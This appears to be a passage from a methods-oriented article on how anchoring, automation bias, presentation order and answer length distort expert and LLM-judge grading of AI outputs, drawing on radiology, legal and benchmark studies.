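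The experiment did not test radiologists reading without AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports, but a simple model can estimate their unaided accuracy. Suppose a radiologist adopts the AI's suggestion on a share *a* of the mammograms, her adoption rate, and reads the rest independently with accuracy *q*. She will be right on *a* + (1 − *a*)*q* of the mammograms with correct suggestions and on (1 − *a*)*q* of those with wrong ones. The difference between the two is the adoption rate. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

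| Experience | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Implied adoption rate | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

This rough model assumes that both sets of images were equally difficult and that radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions than correct ones. Still, it suggests that the system helped inexperienced readers, who were right about 62% of the time across the 40 images, compared with an implied 49% alone. Very experienced readers gained nothing, at 71% compared with 72%.

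An overall gain does little to help check an LLM judge, though, because the radiologists did worst on the cases where the machine was wrong.

Another mammography experiment shows an omission error. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so at least part of the problem was that they searched less, not just that they saw a cancer and deferred to the machine.

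*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports commission errors among nine readers who assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected readers more here than in Dratsch's experiment, but the numbers are small, and an expert may find it easier to dismiss a flag on a specific spot than to reject a category for a whole image.

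Language models usually give reasons with their verdicts, which raises the further question of how those reasons affect experts' judgements. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw the model's answer and tried again, then saw its reasoning and tried a third time. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio of 46 (95% interval 6 to 5,868). An unchanged answer also does not show bias, because a physician who ignored bad advice would keep her first answer too. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses negatively, so some of them probably recognised a poor answer even when doing so did not help them find a better one.

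The effect can also differ between parts of one judgement. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied breast imaging residents who saw erroneous risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the error. The reverse, a wrong category with correct management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Brewer and colleagues found nearly the opposite with irrelevant numbers, which changed doctors' probability estimates but not their treatment choices. One possible reason is that an AI's risk estimate seems directly relevant to what to do next, while an arbitrary number does not. Similarly, when a grader gives both rubric marks and an overall recommendation, an AI's verdict might change the recommendation but not the marks.

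Not every change after seeing a machine's verdict is due to bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had changed their ratings of mammograms. Their reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. These are only self-reports, but a researcher can at least check the image for an overlooked finding.

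Experts can also catch many of a machine's errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists using a model called AMIE reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations and that cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, but an invented detail is relatively easy to check against the patient's file. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice improved accuracy and wrong advice reduced it below the level without AI.

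The evidence for simple remedies is weak. Dratsch suggested three possible remedies to RSNA, the North American radiology society: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable. But accountability had no effect on anchoring in the experiment by Brewer and colleagues, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Warnings can also fail. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest radiographs in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

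All these experiments involved medical staff, and most involved images. A lawyer checking a machine's marks on a contract can reread the clause, which might make her more independent than a radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow. But she might also skip the rereading to save time. The medical results show that professional training alone is not enough to make a grade independent of a verdict the grader has seen.

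### Blind scores and later approval

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, annotators scored answers blind and then assessed the automated scores for the same answers. The main results come from ten answers to business school cases, each graded by all three annotators. Their blind scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the automated scores, and only 40% were within ten percentage points of them. After seeing the automated scores and the reasons for them, the annotators rated 96% of these scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of comparisons, they preferred the automated score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

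The 0.54 correlation and the 96% acceptance rate could both be accurate without anchoring, although the gap between them looks like it. The correlation measures whether answers with higher human scores also had higher automated scores. Judging a score "acceptable" is a looser test, since graders can defend several scores for the same answer. An annotator who gave an answer 60% on her own rubric might find 75% reasonable on someone else's. The annotators judged 96% of the automated rubrics to be closely aligned with their own or different but still valid. Two annotators' scores for the same answer were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. If the LLM judge were a fourth competent grader with its own rubric, neither a modest correlation nor high acceptance would be surprising.

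The annotators may also have learned something from the judge. Its reasons could have helped them notice part of an answer they had missed, and accepting its score would then be a correction.

But tolerance alone cannot easily explain the 74%. Only 40% of the scores were within ten points, so in about a third of all comparisons annotators must have preferred the automated score or called it equivalent even though it was more than ten points from their own. That could reflect learning, deference or anchoring. The study could have tested this by showing annotators some automated scores secretly raised or lowered by 20 points. If they had accepted 96% of those too, the acceptance rate would be weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. Without such a test, the blind scores are better evidence of how closely the judge matches human graders, although ten answers are too few for a precise estimate.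 A study that used only confirm-or-correct review would have had no blind scores to compare with the 96%.

### How a shared verdict inflates agreement

A short calculation shows how much seeing the same verdict can raise graders' agreement with one another and with the machine. Suppose two graders each have an adoption rate of *a*, and that which items they adopt is independent of each other and of the items' difficulty. When judging independently, they agree with each other on a share *g* of items and with the machine on a share *m*. Then

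agreement with the machine = a + (1 − a)m

agreement between graders = a² + 2a(1 − a)m + (1 − a)²g

In the second formula, a² is the share of items on which both graders adopt the verdict and so always agree. On a share 2a(1 − a) of items, one grader adopts the verdict and the other judges independently, so they agree as often as an independent grader agrees with the machine. On the rest, both judge independently.

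If each grader adopts the machine's verdict 50% of the time, and independent verdicts match the machine's and each other 60% of the time, graders agree with the machine in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of cases. They agree with each other in 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 70%.

| Adoption rate | Agreement with the machine | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 70% | 62.5% |
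| 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 75% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two equally common labels, an increase in agreement from 60% to 70% doubles kappa from 0.2 to 0.4. At low adoption rates, agreement between graders barely rises, while their agreement with the machine rises quickly. A study could therefore find ordinary agreement among its experts and still greatly overestimate how well an LLM judge matches them. Agreement between graders is inflated more if both defer to the machine on the same difficult items. If they adopted its verdict on the same half of the items, they would agree on 80%.

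If the machine is usually right, experts who adopt its verdicts could give more accurate grades as well as more similar ones. But a researcher can no longer treat two matching grades as independent evidence. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about their field, where researchers treat high agreement among annotators as a sign of reliability.

The first formula gives an adoption rate for their experiment of (0.81 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 68% at the lowest overlap with suggestions and 78% at the highest. These figures treat the majority vote of five crowdworkers as a single grader. An individual's adoption rate could be lower, because a majority vote magnifies a tendency that the voters share.

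The same caution applies to *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find faulty steps in medical reasoning. *MedPRMBench* used language models to insert errors into correct chains of reasoning and recorded which steps were wrong. Practising physicians then reviewed the chains and these proposed labels. To measure agreement, two physicians independently annotated each of 1,000 cases, with 5,763 reasoning steps in total. The physicians agreed on 84.71% of the steps, for a kappa of 0.691.

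The two physicians in a pair could not see each other's work, but they saw the same proposed labels. If a physician accepted those labels as accurate, they became her labels. The kappa of 0.691 therefore measures the physicians' agreement after both had seen the same proposed labels, and they might have agreed less without them.

The possible effect is large. A kappa of 0.691 with 84.71% agreement implies chance agreement of about 50%. If physicians judging independently agreed with the system as often as with each other, an adoption rate of 50% would mean independent agreement of about 80% and a kappa of about 0.59, and an adoption rate of 75% would mean independent agreement of 65% and a kappa of about 0.29. Zheng and colleagues do not report the adoption rate, and could estimate it only if some physicians had labelled the steps without seeing the proposals.

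Physicians often had good reason to trust the proposed labels, because the system had inserted the errors itself and compared the texts to find what had changed. The review also seems to have improved the data. Training a model on physician-reviewed labels raised the share of errors it found by 6.55 percentage points and cut its false alarms on correct chains from 5.6% to 2.1%. But physicians had reviewed the test labels in the same way, so learning any bias the review introduced would also raise a model's score.

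A later step favoured the machines further. The developers accepted a physician's corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them, and dropped the 1,600 cases whose corrections failed this vote. This filter did not affect the kappa, which the developers calculated from the initial annotations, but it removed cases in which physicians and language models disagreed. Those cases could have been especially useful for testing whether language models make mistakes that physicians notice.

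### LLM judges and earlier scores

LLM judges are also influenced by earlier verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In the baseline condition, the judge saw the task, the answer and a rubric. A second condition also told the judge that the answer was a revision. The anchored condition added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The judges did not know that the score was random.

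The researchers made 192,000 calls and obtained 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline. Cohen's d is the difference in mean scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. An answer counted as accepted if it scored at least 4.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
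| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals are entirely below zero, although two of those effects are tiny. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for the other kinds of text. All eight models date from before 2026, and the differences between them do not track model size, so the results are a poor guide to how a newer judge would behave.

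Probably not all of this is anchoring in the usual sense. Every prior score was below the pass mark, which could have suggested to the judges that the answer had already failed on an earlier attempt. The anchored prompt also contained an attempt number that the revision prompt lacked, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score. If the judges had anchored on the score itself, higher prior scores should have produced higher new ones. GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, its score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score, an anchoring index of 27%.

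Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores removed the relationship with the size of the prior score, but the overall drop was still 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking it to reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63.

They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no label but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label instead, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched 17 to the wrong label it was shown. When told to ignore the label, it switched 7 of 163, and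 its accuracy did not fall. The warning worked on this task but had failed on the summary, so a team that relies on one would need to test it on its own data.

An LLM judge that sees an expert's grade could therefore agree with it too often, as experts can when they see a judge's grade. The judge's bias is easier to fix, since researchers can leave the expert's grade out of the prompt.

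## The order in which outputs are shown

The other outputs a grader has seen can influence her grade, even if she has seen no earlier verdict on the output she is grading. An order effect is a change in a grade caused by the output's position or by what the grader saw before it. Four kinds of order effect matter when people grade AI outputs.

In a contrast effect, the grade moves away from the previous item's grade. A physician who has just read a chatbot answer recommending a dangerous dose may give the next answer, a mediocre one, 4 out of 5 when she would normally give it a 3.

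In assimilation, the grade moves towards the previous item. A lawyer who has just read an excellent contract summary may be in a generous mood and forgive the next one for leaving out a clause. This resembles anchoring, but the influence comes from a different output rather than a verdict on the same one.

Drift is a gradual change in standards over a session. An accountant may start by penalizing every spreadsheet without explanatory notes, then stop after seeing fifty of them. Fatigue can have a similar effect if she checks fewer formulas late in the day.

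The fourth effect, position preference, occurs in side-by-side comparisons. A grader who tends to prefer the legal memo she reads first will favour the system whose memos usually come first.

Contrast and assimilation can cancel out. If some graders score an answer too high because the previous one was bad, and others score it too low because they are still irritated, successive grades may look unrelated on average even though order affected many of them.

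### The 120-order experiment

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) tested how an item's position in a series affects its score. They used circles instead of AI outputs so that the correct answer was never in doubt. Each of 240 crowdworkers saw five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. The workers knew how many circles to expect, could not go back, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

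Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders of the five circles, so each circle appeared equally often in every position. The sizes were easy to tell apart side by side, so most errors should have come from memory and from uncertainty about the scale.

The two smallest circles received lower scores the later they appeared. The largest circle received higher scores the later it appeared, but its scores rose less than the smallest circles' scores fell. Scores for the different sizes were closest together in the first position.

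The likely reason is caution, since a worker who sees a big circle first doesn't know whether a bigger one is coming. Similarly, an expert scoring the first of fifty legal memos may avoid giving 9s and 10s in case a better one comes later.

Wang and Pananjady proposed a simple model of this behaviour. If an item is in position t, and r is its rank among the items so far (1 for the lowest), its score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

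score = r / (t + 1) + noise

The table shows the scores that the formula gives without noise.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest item | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Strongest item | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The formula comes from a mathematical proof rather than an estimate based on the workers' scores. When every order is equally likely, scoring this way minimizes the expected squared error in predicting an item's final rank. A grader who follows the formula therefore does as well as she can with what she knows, and the distortion arises because she can't see the later items.

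Her scores can still put the items in the wrong order. Suppose five answers arrive with true ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 5 is the best. The formula gives them 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The last answer is better than the first but gets a lower score because it follows three stronger ones. In a separate experiment, 50 crowdworkers saw circles whose sizes followed this order, and 40 of them failed to score the last circle above the first. When asked, 16 of those 40 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger. When the first and last circles swapped places, only 1 of another 50 workers got the comparison wrong.

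The proposed correction is an algorithm that runs the formula backwards. For each score, it finds the best-fitting rank among the items so far and inserts the item at that place in a growing list. In the example, the last score is 0.33, or 2/6, which means second from the bottom of five. The algorithm therefore correctly places the last answer just above the first.

Graders have some basis for comparison before they score their first item. Larger circles got higher scores even when they were shown first, perhaps because the workers had seen shapes in the instructions and knew how big their screens were. A second version of the algorithm allows for this by treating the grader as if she had already seen some number of items. The larger that number, the less the algorithm changes her scores.

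The correction had mixed results. On the data from all 120 orders, it overcorrected, and ranking the circles by their raw scores worked better. It improved the rankings in two experiments with deliberately awkward orders, but in one of them only when the setting for prior experience was suitable. Researchers grading real outputs rarely know which setting is suitable. Wang and Pananjady suggest using the corrected ranking to find cases that need another look, while keeping the original scores.

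### When contrast is a mistake

Another of their experiments looks like strong evidence of contrast. Fifty crowdworkers each saw ten circles, and the last five were always large. The large circles received a mean score of 8.99 out of 10 when the first five were small, but only 6.78 when the first five were the same large circles.

Most of this gap follows from the instructions, since workers had to place each circle relative to all ten. In the first group, the large circles were the top half of the set, so their correct average was about 8. In the second group, they were the whole set, so their correct average was about 5.5. The correct gap was therefore about 2.5 points, slightly more than the workers' 2.2.

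The change within the second group is better evidence of bias. The same five circles averaged 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, although the correct answers had not changed. The workers seem to have become stricter as they learned that all the circles were large, which is a form of drift.

Whether contrast is a mistake in expert grading also depends on what the grader is asked to judge. A grader deciding whether an answer is among the best tenth of a set should compare it with the others. But the previous answer is irrelevant when she is checking whether an answer tells a user with chest pain to seek emergency care.

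### Judges, essay markers and annotators

Wang and Pananjady review several field studies that found order effects among professionals. In figure skating, performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. In court decisions and loan reviews, each decision tended to go the opposite way from the one before. This looks like contrast, but it could also be the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of approvals makes a rejection due. Studies of sports judging have found both contrast and assimilation. In hiring, assessors marked candidates more harshly after being generous to earlier ones. Researchers have also found drift in the marking of school essays, music performances and clinical skills.

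These professionals were judging people, not AI outputs, but their results suggest that order effects are not limited to careless crowdworkers. Experience should still help. An essay marker who has read thousands of scripts has a settled idea of a good essay, and her supervisors can include essays with known scores to check whether her standards have moved. Wang and Pananjady note that this works when the quality of the essays changes slowly, but the quality of AI outputs may change faster. A physician who learned her standards on an older chatbot may find the first fifty answers from a new one exceptionally good and then adjust her standards.

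In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months after the first round, two of them rated 250 of the texts again and then gave interviews. One said that after several subjective texts in a row, she might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have, which would be a contrast effect.

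This is one person's recollection, and the researchers did not measure the effect. The annotators were paid recruits, not crowdworkers, and the texts were news articles and web pages, not AI outputs. But each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so contrast would have affected their judgments of different texts and lowered their agreement. Gailit and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the disagreement, and cite earlier reports of order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

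It is hard to tell from the second round why the ratings changed. The two annotators' new ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ones. The different order could have changed their ratings, but so could four months away from the task. The researchers had also chosen most of the 250 texts because the original ratings disagreed so strongly. Some of those extreme ratings were probably accidents, so agreement would have improved anyway.

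### Human preferences for first or second place

The largest recent collections of human comparisons of AI outputs show at most a small average preference for one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators at the data company Scale AI chose between two responses. Based on the combined choices of three to five annotators per task, Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. Most of this difference came from slight preferences, which favored Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

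This pattern would appear if annotators tended to choose the second response when the decision was close. It would also appear if the better models were placed second slightly more often, which Wang and colleagues could not rule out. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings also favoured Response 2, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but the annotators could see both responses when they gave those ratings, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

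The lean towards Response 2 disappeared in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which has 40,476 comparisons. The average preference was −0.003, compared with 0.065 in the earlier dataset, on a scale where negative values favour Response 1. An average near zero suggests that order had little net effect on the overall results, but individual graders could still have strong preferences in opposite directions.

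Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a larger lean towards response A in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark in seven languages. Trained annotators compared responses on five criteria. Excluding ties, they chose A in 58–64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. This would be good evidence of a position preference if the order was random, but it could reflect quality if stronger models appeared more often as A.

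Order had a much larger effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which balanced who spoke first. In its debates without an added bias, human judges chose the correct side 75% of the time when that side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. This comparison used only 72 judgements, and a debate in which each side attacks the other is quite different from two memos shown side by side.

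Only some of this evidence comes from specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used specialist annotators for its science, code and multilingual comparisons, and the average preference for one position was low in each of those subsets. *PRIMEAPE* instead favoured prompts that people could judge without special expertise. These averages don't show how strongly position affects an individual expert, such as a cardiologist comparing two treatment plans. She may know enough to ignore position, but the options she compares may also be closer in quality.

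### Position bias in LLM judges

Researchers can measure position bias more easily in LLM judges than in human experts, because they can show an LLM the same pair many times with no memory of earlier trials. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. Answer A won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the GPT-4o-mini result was statistically significant (p = 0.024).

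Yagubyan interprets the 72% as a preference for the first answer. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and GPT-4o wrote every answer B, so the judge may instead have preferred its own writing. The paper also describes the order as random across trials. If it was, "A" identifies an answer rather than a position, and the 72% does not measure position bias. The judge's separate scores for the two sets of answers did not differ significantly, which counts against a strong preference for its own writing. But both sets averaged above 9 out of 10, leaving little room for a difference to show.

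Swapping the order of the two answers is a better test. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve LLM judges and found a preference for the answer shown first, which varied in strength by criterion and language.

Other judges favor the second answer. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) randomized the order of the answers in 27,734 pairs. GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The human choices in the same data were split almost exactly 50–50, but this can't be used to measure human position bias because the researchers reshuffled the answers after people had chosen, which would have erased any trace of the original order.

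The bias can also vary within one model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across runs, and in the median run, order decided 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another, although both runs made the same comparison on the same day. A correction based on one run could therefore be wrong for the next.

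Order matters most when the answers are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that position bias was more noticeable between models of similar ability and could almost vanish when one was much better. Order can also change how closely an AI judge appears to agree with people. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), moving the human-preferred answer from first to second place raised the AI judge's agreement with the humans from 63.0% to 69.3%, although the answers and human verdicts were unchanged.

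### Why a fixed order can look more reliable

Suppose graders choose independently and would prefer output A to output B 70% of the time if position had no effect. If being shown first adds 10 percentage points to an output's chance of winning, A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second.

If A is always first, its win rate is 80%. Two graders agree when both choose A or both choose B, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

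If each grader gets her own random order, A wins 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% of the time, which is its true win rate. Two graders now agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

| Design | A's win rate | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 80% | 68% |
| A always second | 60% | 52% |
| Random order, the same for both graders | 70% | 60% |
| Separate random order for each grader | 70% | 58% |

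Always showing A first gives the highest agreement of the four designs because it pushes both graders in the same direction, but its win rate is wrong. Randomizing the order makes position favour A as often as B. Position still affects individual choices, but its effect on the average becomes noise instead of bias, and collecting more grades reduces that noise. With 100 graders, the standard error of A's win rate is about 4.6 percentage points with random orders and 4.0 with A always first, but the A-first estimate converges on the wrong value, 80%, as graders are added.

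Showing outputs in a fixed order raises agreement between graders when the favoured position goes to the output that would have won anyway, but it can lower agreement otherwise. For example, if graders truly preferred A only 30% of the time and putting it first raised its win rate to 40%, agreement would fall from 58% to 52%.

Correcting agreement for chance removes the false advantage in this example, at least if every pair in the study has the same 70–30 split. Chance agreement would be 68% with A always first and 58% with separate random orders, so kappa would be zero in both designs. But if the two graders share a random order that changes from pair to pair, they agree 60% of the time, compared with the 58% expected by chance. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.05, which would look like genuine agreement but come from the graders' shared reaction to position.

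Researchers who have recorded the order can also estimate its effect. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining LLM judges with human preferences, builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a quality score and predicts the winner from the difference. An extended form of the model adds a term for position:

log-odds that A beats B = qA − qB + δz

Here qA and qB are the quality scores, z is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, and δ is the strength of the position effect. In the example, the log-odds are 1.39 when A is first and 0.41 when it is second. The quality difference is half their sum, 0.90, and the position effect is half the gap between them, 0.49. A quality difference of 0.90 corresponds to a win rate of 71% rather than 70% because the model adds the position effect to the log-odds, while the example added it to the percentage.

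The calculation needs comparisons in both orders. If A always came first, the data would contain only the 1.39, and any split of it between quality and position would fit equally well.

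## Length, style, source labels and overall impressions

Graders can favour longer outputs, and randomizing the order of two outputs does not remove this bias because length does not depend on position. They can also favour fluent or confident writing, react to a label saying that an AI wrote the text, let one strong impression affect all their scores, or grade more strictly than their colleagues throughout. All of these can look like anchoring. For example, if an expert and an LLM judge both favour long answers, their grades will match more often, just as they would if the expert had seen the judge's verdict.

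### Length in clinicians' choices

A grader who lacks the time to check every claim in a long answer may treat its length as a sign of thoroughness and score it too high. Longer answers can also score higher without any bias in the grader, because more text has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. But asking for detail also changes what an answer covers, so the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores.

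*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own questions and compared answers from two randomly selected models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. When the analysis controlled for model and formatting, length no longer predicted the choice, although bold text and lists did. Wu and colleagues infer that length adds little to perceived quality. That may be too strong, because if a model wins because it writes long answers, the analysis can attribute those wins to the model instead of the length.

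*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers on separate criteria. Again, the preferred answers tended to be longer. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three "surface" features, but completeness is more than a surface feature when an incomplete answer could omit a drug warning.

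The clinicians rarely chose the answer they had rated lower for harmlessness (4% of comparisons) or accuracy (2%). In another 42%, they had rated the two answers as equally harmless, so their choice must have depended on something else. Still, length was a poor indicator of safety. Clinicians gave failing accuracy scores to about 50% of the longer responses and 24% of the shorter ones, perhaps partly because harder questions led to longer answers.

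### JudgmentBench and the length objection

The most direct test of length with expert graders comes from *JudgmentBench*, which was designed to compare rubrics with pairwise choices. It uses 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a motion to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level differed only in how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance they requested. The differences were deliberately subtle, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons.

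The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. Each attorney used an expert rubric to score an answer from each level on one task, then compared three answers in pairs on the next. No attorney used both methods on the same task. The attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

For each task, the developers pooled the judgements into a ranking of the three levels and correlated it with the intended order. The mean rank correlation was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the intended order, and random rankings would average 0. Choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

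Attorneys and rubrics differed less on individual judgements than these correlations suggest. Attorneys chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. About 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task, and pooling their judgements magnifies a modest edge. If each attorney is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics less because two answers from different levels earned the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria.

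However, excellent answers typically had about twice as many words as intermediate ones, and always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The attorneys could therefore have recovered most of that order from length alone, without noticing quality.

To test this, the developers brought back 12 attorneys to judge 300 of their original pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker, intermediate one so that it was longer by the original margin. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the rewrite had about 3,000.

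| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer chosen when longer | Excellent answer chosen when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1). The developers then split the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. They assumed that reversing the lengths reversed L and left Q unchanged:

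rate when longer = 50% + Q + L

rate when shorter = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original preference for excellent answers (interval about 44% to 94%). With answers of equal length, attorneys would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. At that rate, the majority of 17 votes would be right only about 72% of the time, so length probably explains much of the 0.908 correlation.

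This does not establish a length bias, because a 3,000-word answer may cover issues that the 1,000-word version left out, which would give attorneys a good reason to prefer it. The attorneys had also judged the original pairs. If some remembered their choices and wanted to be consistent, the experiment may have understated the effect of length.

Seniority may matter too. In the original comparisons, attorneys with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-quality answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less, but the groups had only seven and three members, respectively. Senior attorneys may be less impressed by length, or they may not share the developers' idea of quality.

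The developers did not repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths, so the follow-up can't show whether rubrics prevent the effect. Length can also lower an answer's score when a rubric deducts points. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, excellent answers earned more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4) but also lost more (3.0 versus 1.9), so their totals were slightly lower.

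### When length is part of quality

Favouring long answers is a bias only when length raises the grade more than it raises the quality being graded. A memo to a company's general counsel may need to cover unlikely but expensive risks, and a shorter memo that leaves them out is worse. But a nurse who asks for a maximum dose in an emergency needs one number, so the same grader could rightly favour a shorter answer there.

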